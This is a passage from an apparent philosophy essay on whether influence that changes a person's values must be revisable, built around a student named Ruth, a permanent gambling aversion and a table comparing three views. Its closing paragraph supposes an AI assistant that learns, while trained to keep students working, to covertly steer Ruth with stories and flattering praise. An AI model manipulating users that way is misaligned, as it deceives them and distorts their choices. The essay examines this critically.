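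Revisability might be necessary for influence to be acceptable, even if it is not enough. A reader of Ammann's essay on legitimate value change compared value changes that are dangerous to interrupt to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway risks injury. The reader thought such a change could still be acceptable if the person would endorse it both now and later, when she knows more.

Ammann doubted that there is a single better-informed future self to consult. Depending on her experiences, Ruth might become any of several different people, who would disagree about whether she should have crossed, and it is unclear how anyone could find out today what they would think. These doubts are reasonable, but they apply equally to changes that people can interrupt. They are reasons to be cautious about any appeal to what someone would later endorse, but they do not show that Ruth must be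 able to turn back.

The bridge is also a fairly mild case, because the traveler may be free to walk back after crossing. A harder case would be a treatment that gives people a permanent distaste for gambling. A man who has twice lost his savings reads the evidence, waits six months, and asks for the treatment without pressure from anyone. He can never get rid of the distaste, even if he later has good reason to, so his new preference fails Weimer's condition. Yet it would be odd to say that the doctor violated his autonomy, since the man used his own judgment to decide which of his desires to keep.

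Someone might object that the man at forty cannot consent for himself at seventy, when he might like to play poker with his grandchildren, and this is a good reason to limit such commitments. The treatment removes one narrow interest and leaves him able to question everything else, including whether he should have been treated. If he had asked a doctor to make him permanently loyal to a political party, he would have lost the ability to respond to reasons on many subjects, and his earlier consent would be a much weaker defense.

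### Three verdicts on the career case

In a third version of Ruth's case, she is twenty, has worked in a hospital and has thought carefully about her future, but she worries that she will lose heart during her training. She asks the assistant for a program of exercises that will make her determination to be a doctor permanent, and the program works. The table compares what three views about revisability imply about this case.

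| View | Open persuasion | Covert steering | Permanent change at Ruth's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisability is sufficient | Acceptable | Acceptable | No verdict |
| It is necessary but not sufficient | Acceptable if it meets the other conditions | Wrong if honesty is one of them | Wrong |
| It is one consideration among several | Acceptable | Wrong, but worse if she could not revise | Depends on how much she gives up |

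Anyone who thinks revisability is sufficient has to accept the covert steering. They could claim only that Ruth's wish to be a doctor now deserves respect, which is plausible. Her parents would have no right to forbid her to study medicine just because the company had manipulated her. But they would then be giving up the claim that the company's influence was unobjectionable.

If revisability is necessary but not sufficient, we can also require honesty, and so object to the covert steering for the right reason. Ruth's request is harder for this view, which treats her permanent determination and the gambler's distaste alike, although a career affects far more of a life than a pastime does. If we make an exception for changes that people freely request, revisability is no longer strictly necessary. The view does have an advantage as a rule for developers, because an assistant may not be able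 to tell whether a request is well considered. A company could therefore reasonably refuse to make permanent changes, even if some of them would be acceptable.

Treating revisability as one consideration among several fits the cases best, but it makes judgments less predictable and makes it easier for the company to excuse what it did. It could argue that the country needs doctors and that Ruth will probably enjoy being one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that improves her critical thinking and opens new careers to her. Such benefits may sometimes outweigh the wrong of manipulation. But even philosophers who accept this usually think there is still a moral reason to achieve the same good without manipulation if possible. The company could have done that by making its case to Ruth openly.

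The covert steering might also be unintentional. Suppose the company trained the assistant only to keep students working, and the assistant learned to use stories about doctors and generous praise because these held Ruth's attention. Some philosophers would deny that this is manipulation, but Michael Klenk thinks manipulation is a kind of negligence, in which the influencer does not care whether a method reveals good reasons to the person it affects. If nobody meant to steer Ruth, the company may not have insulted her in Raz's sense. But she would still have planned her career on a false impression of her talents, and the company should have checked what the assistant was learning from its training.
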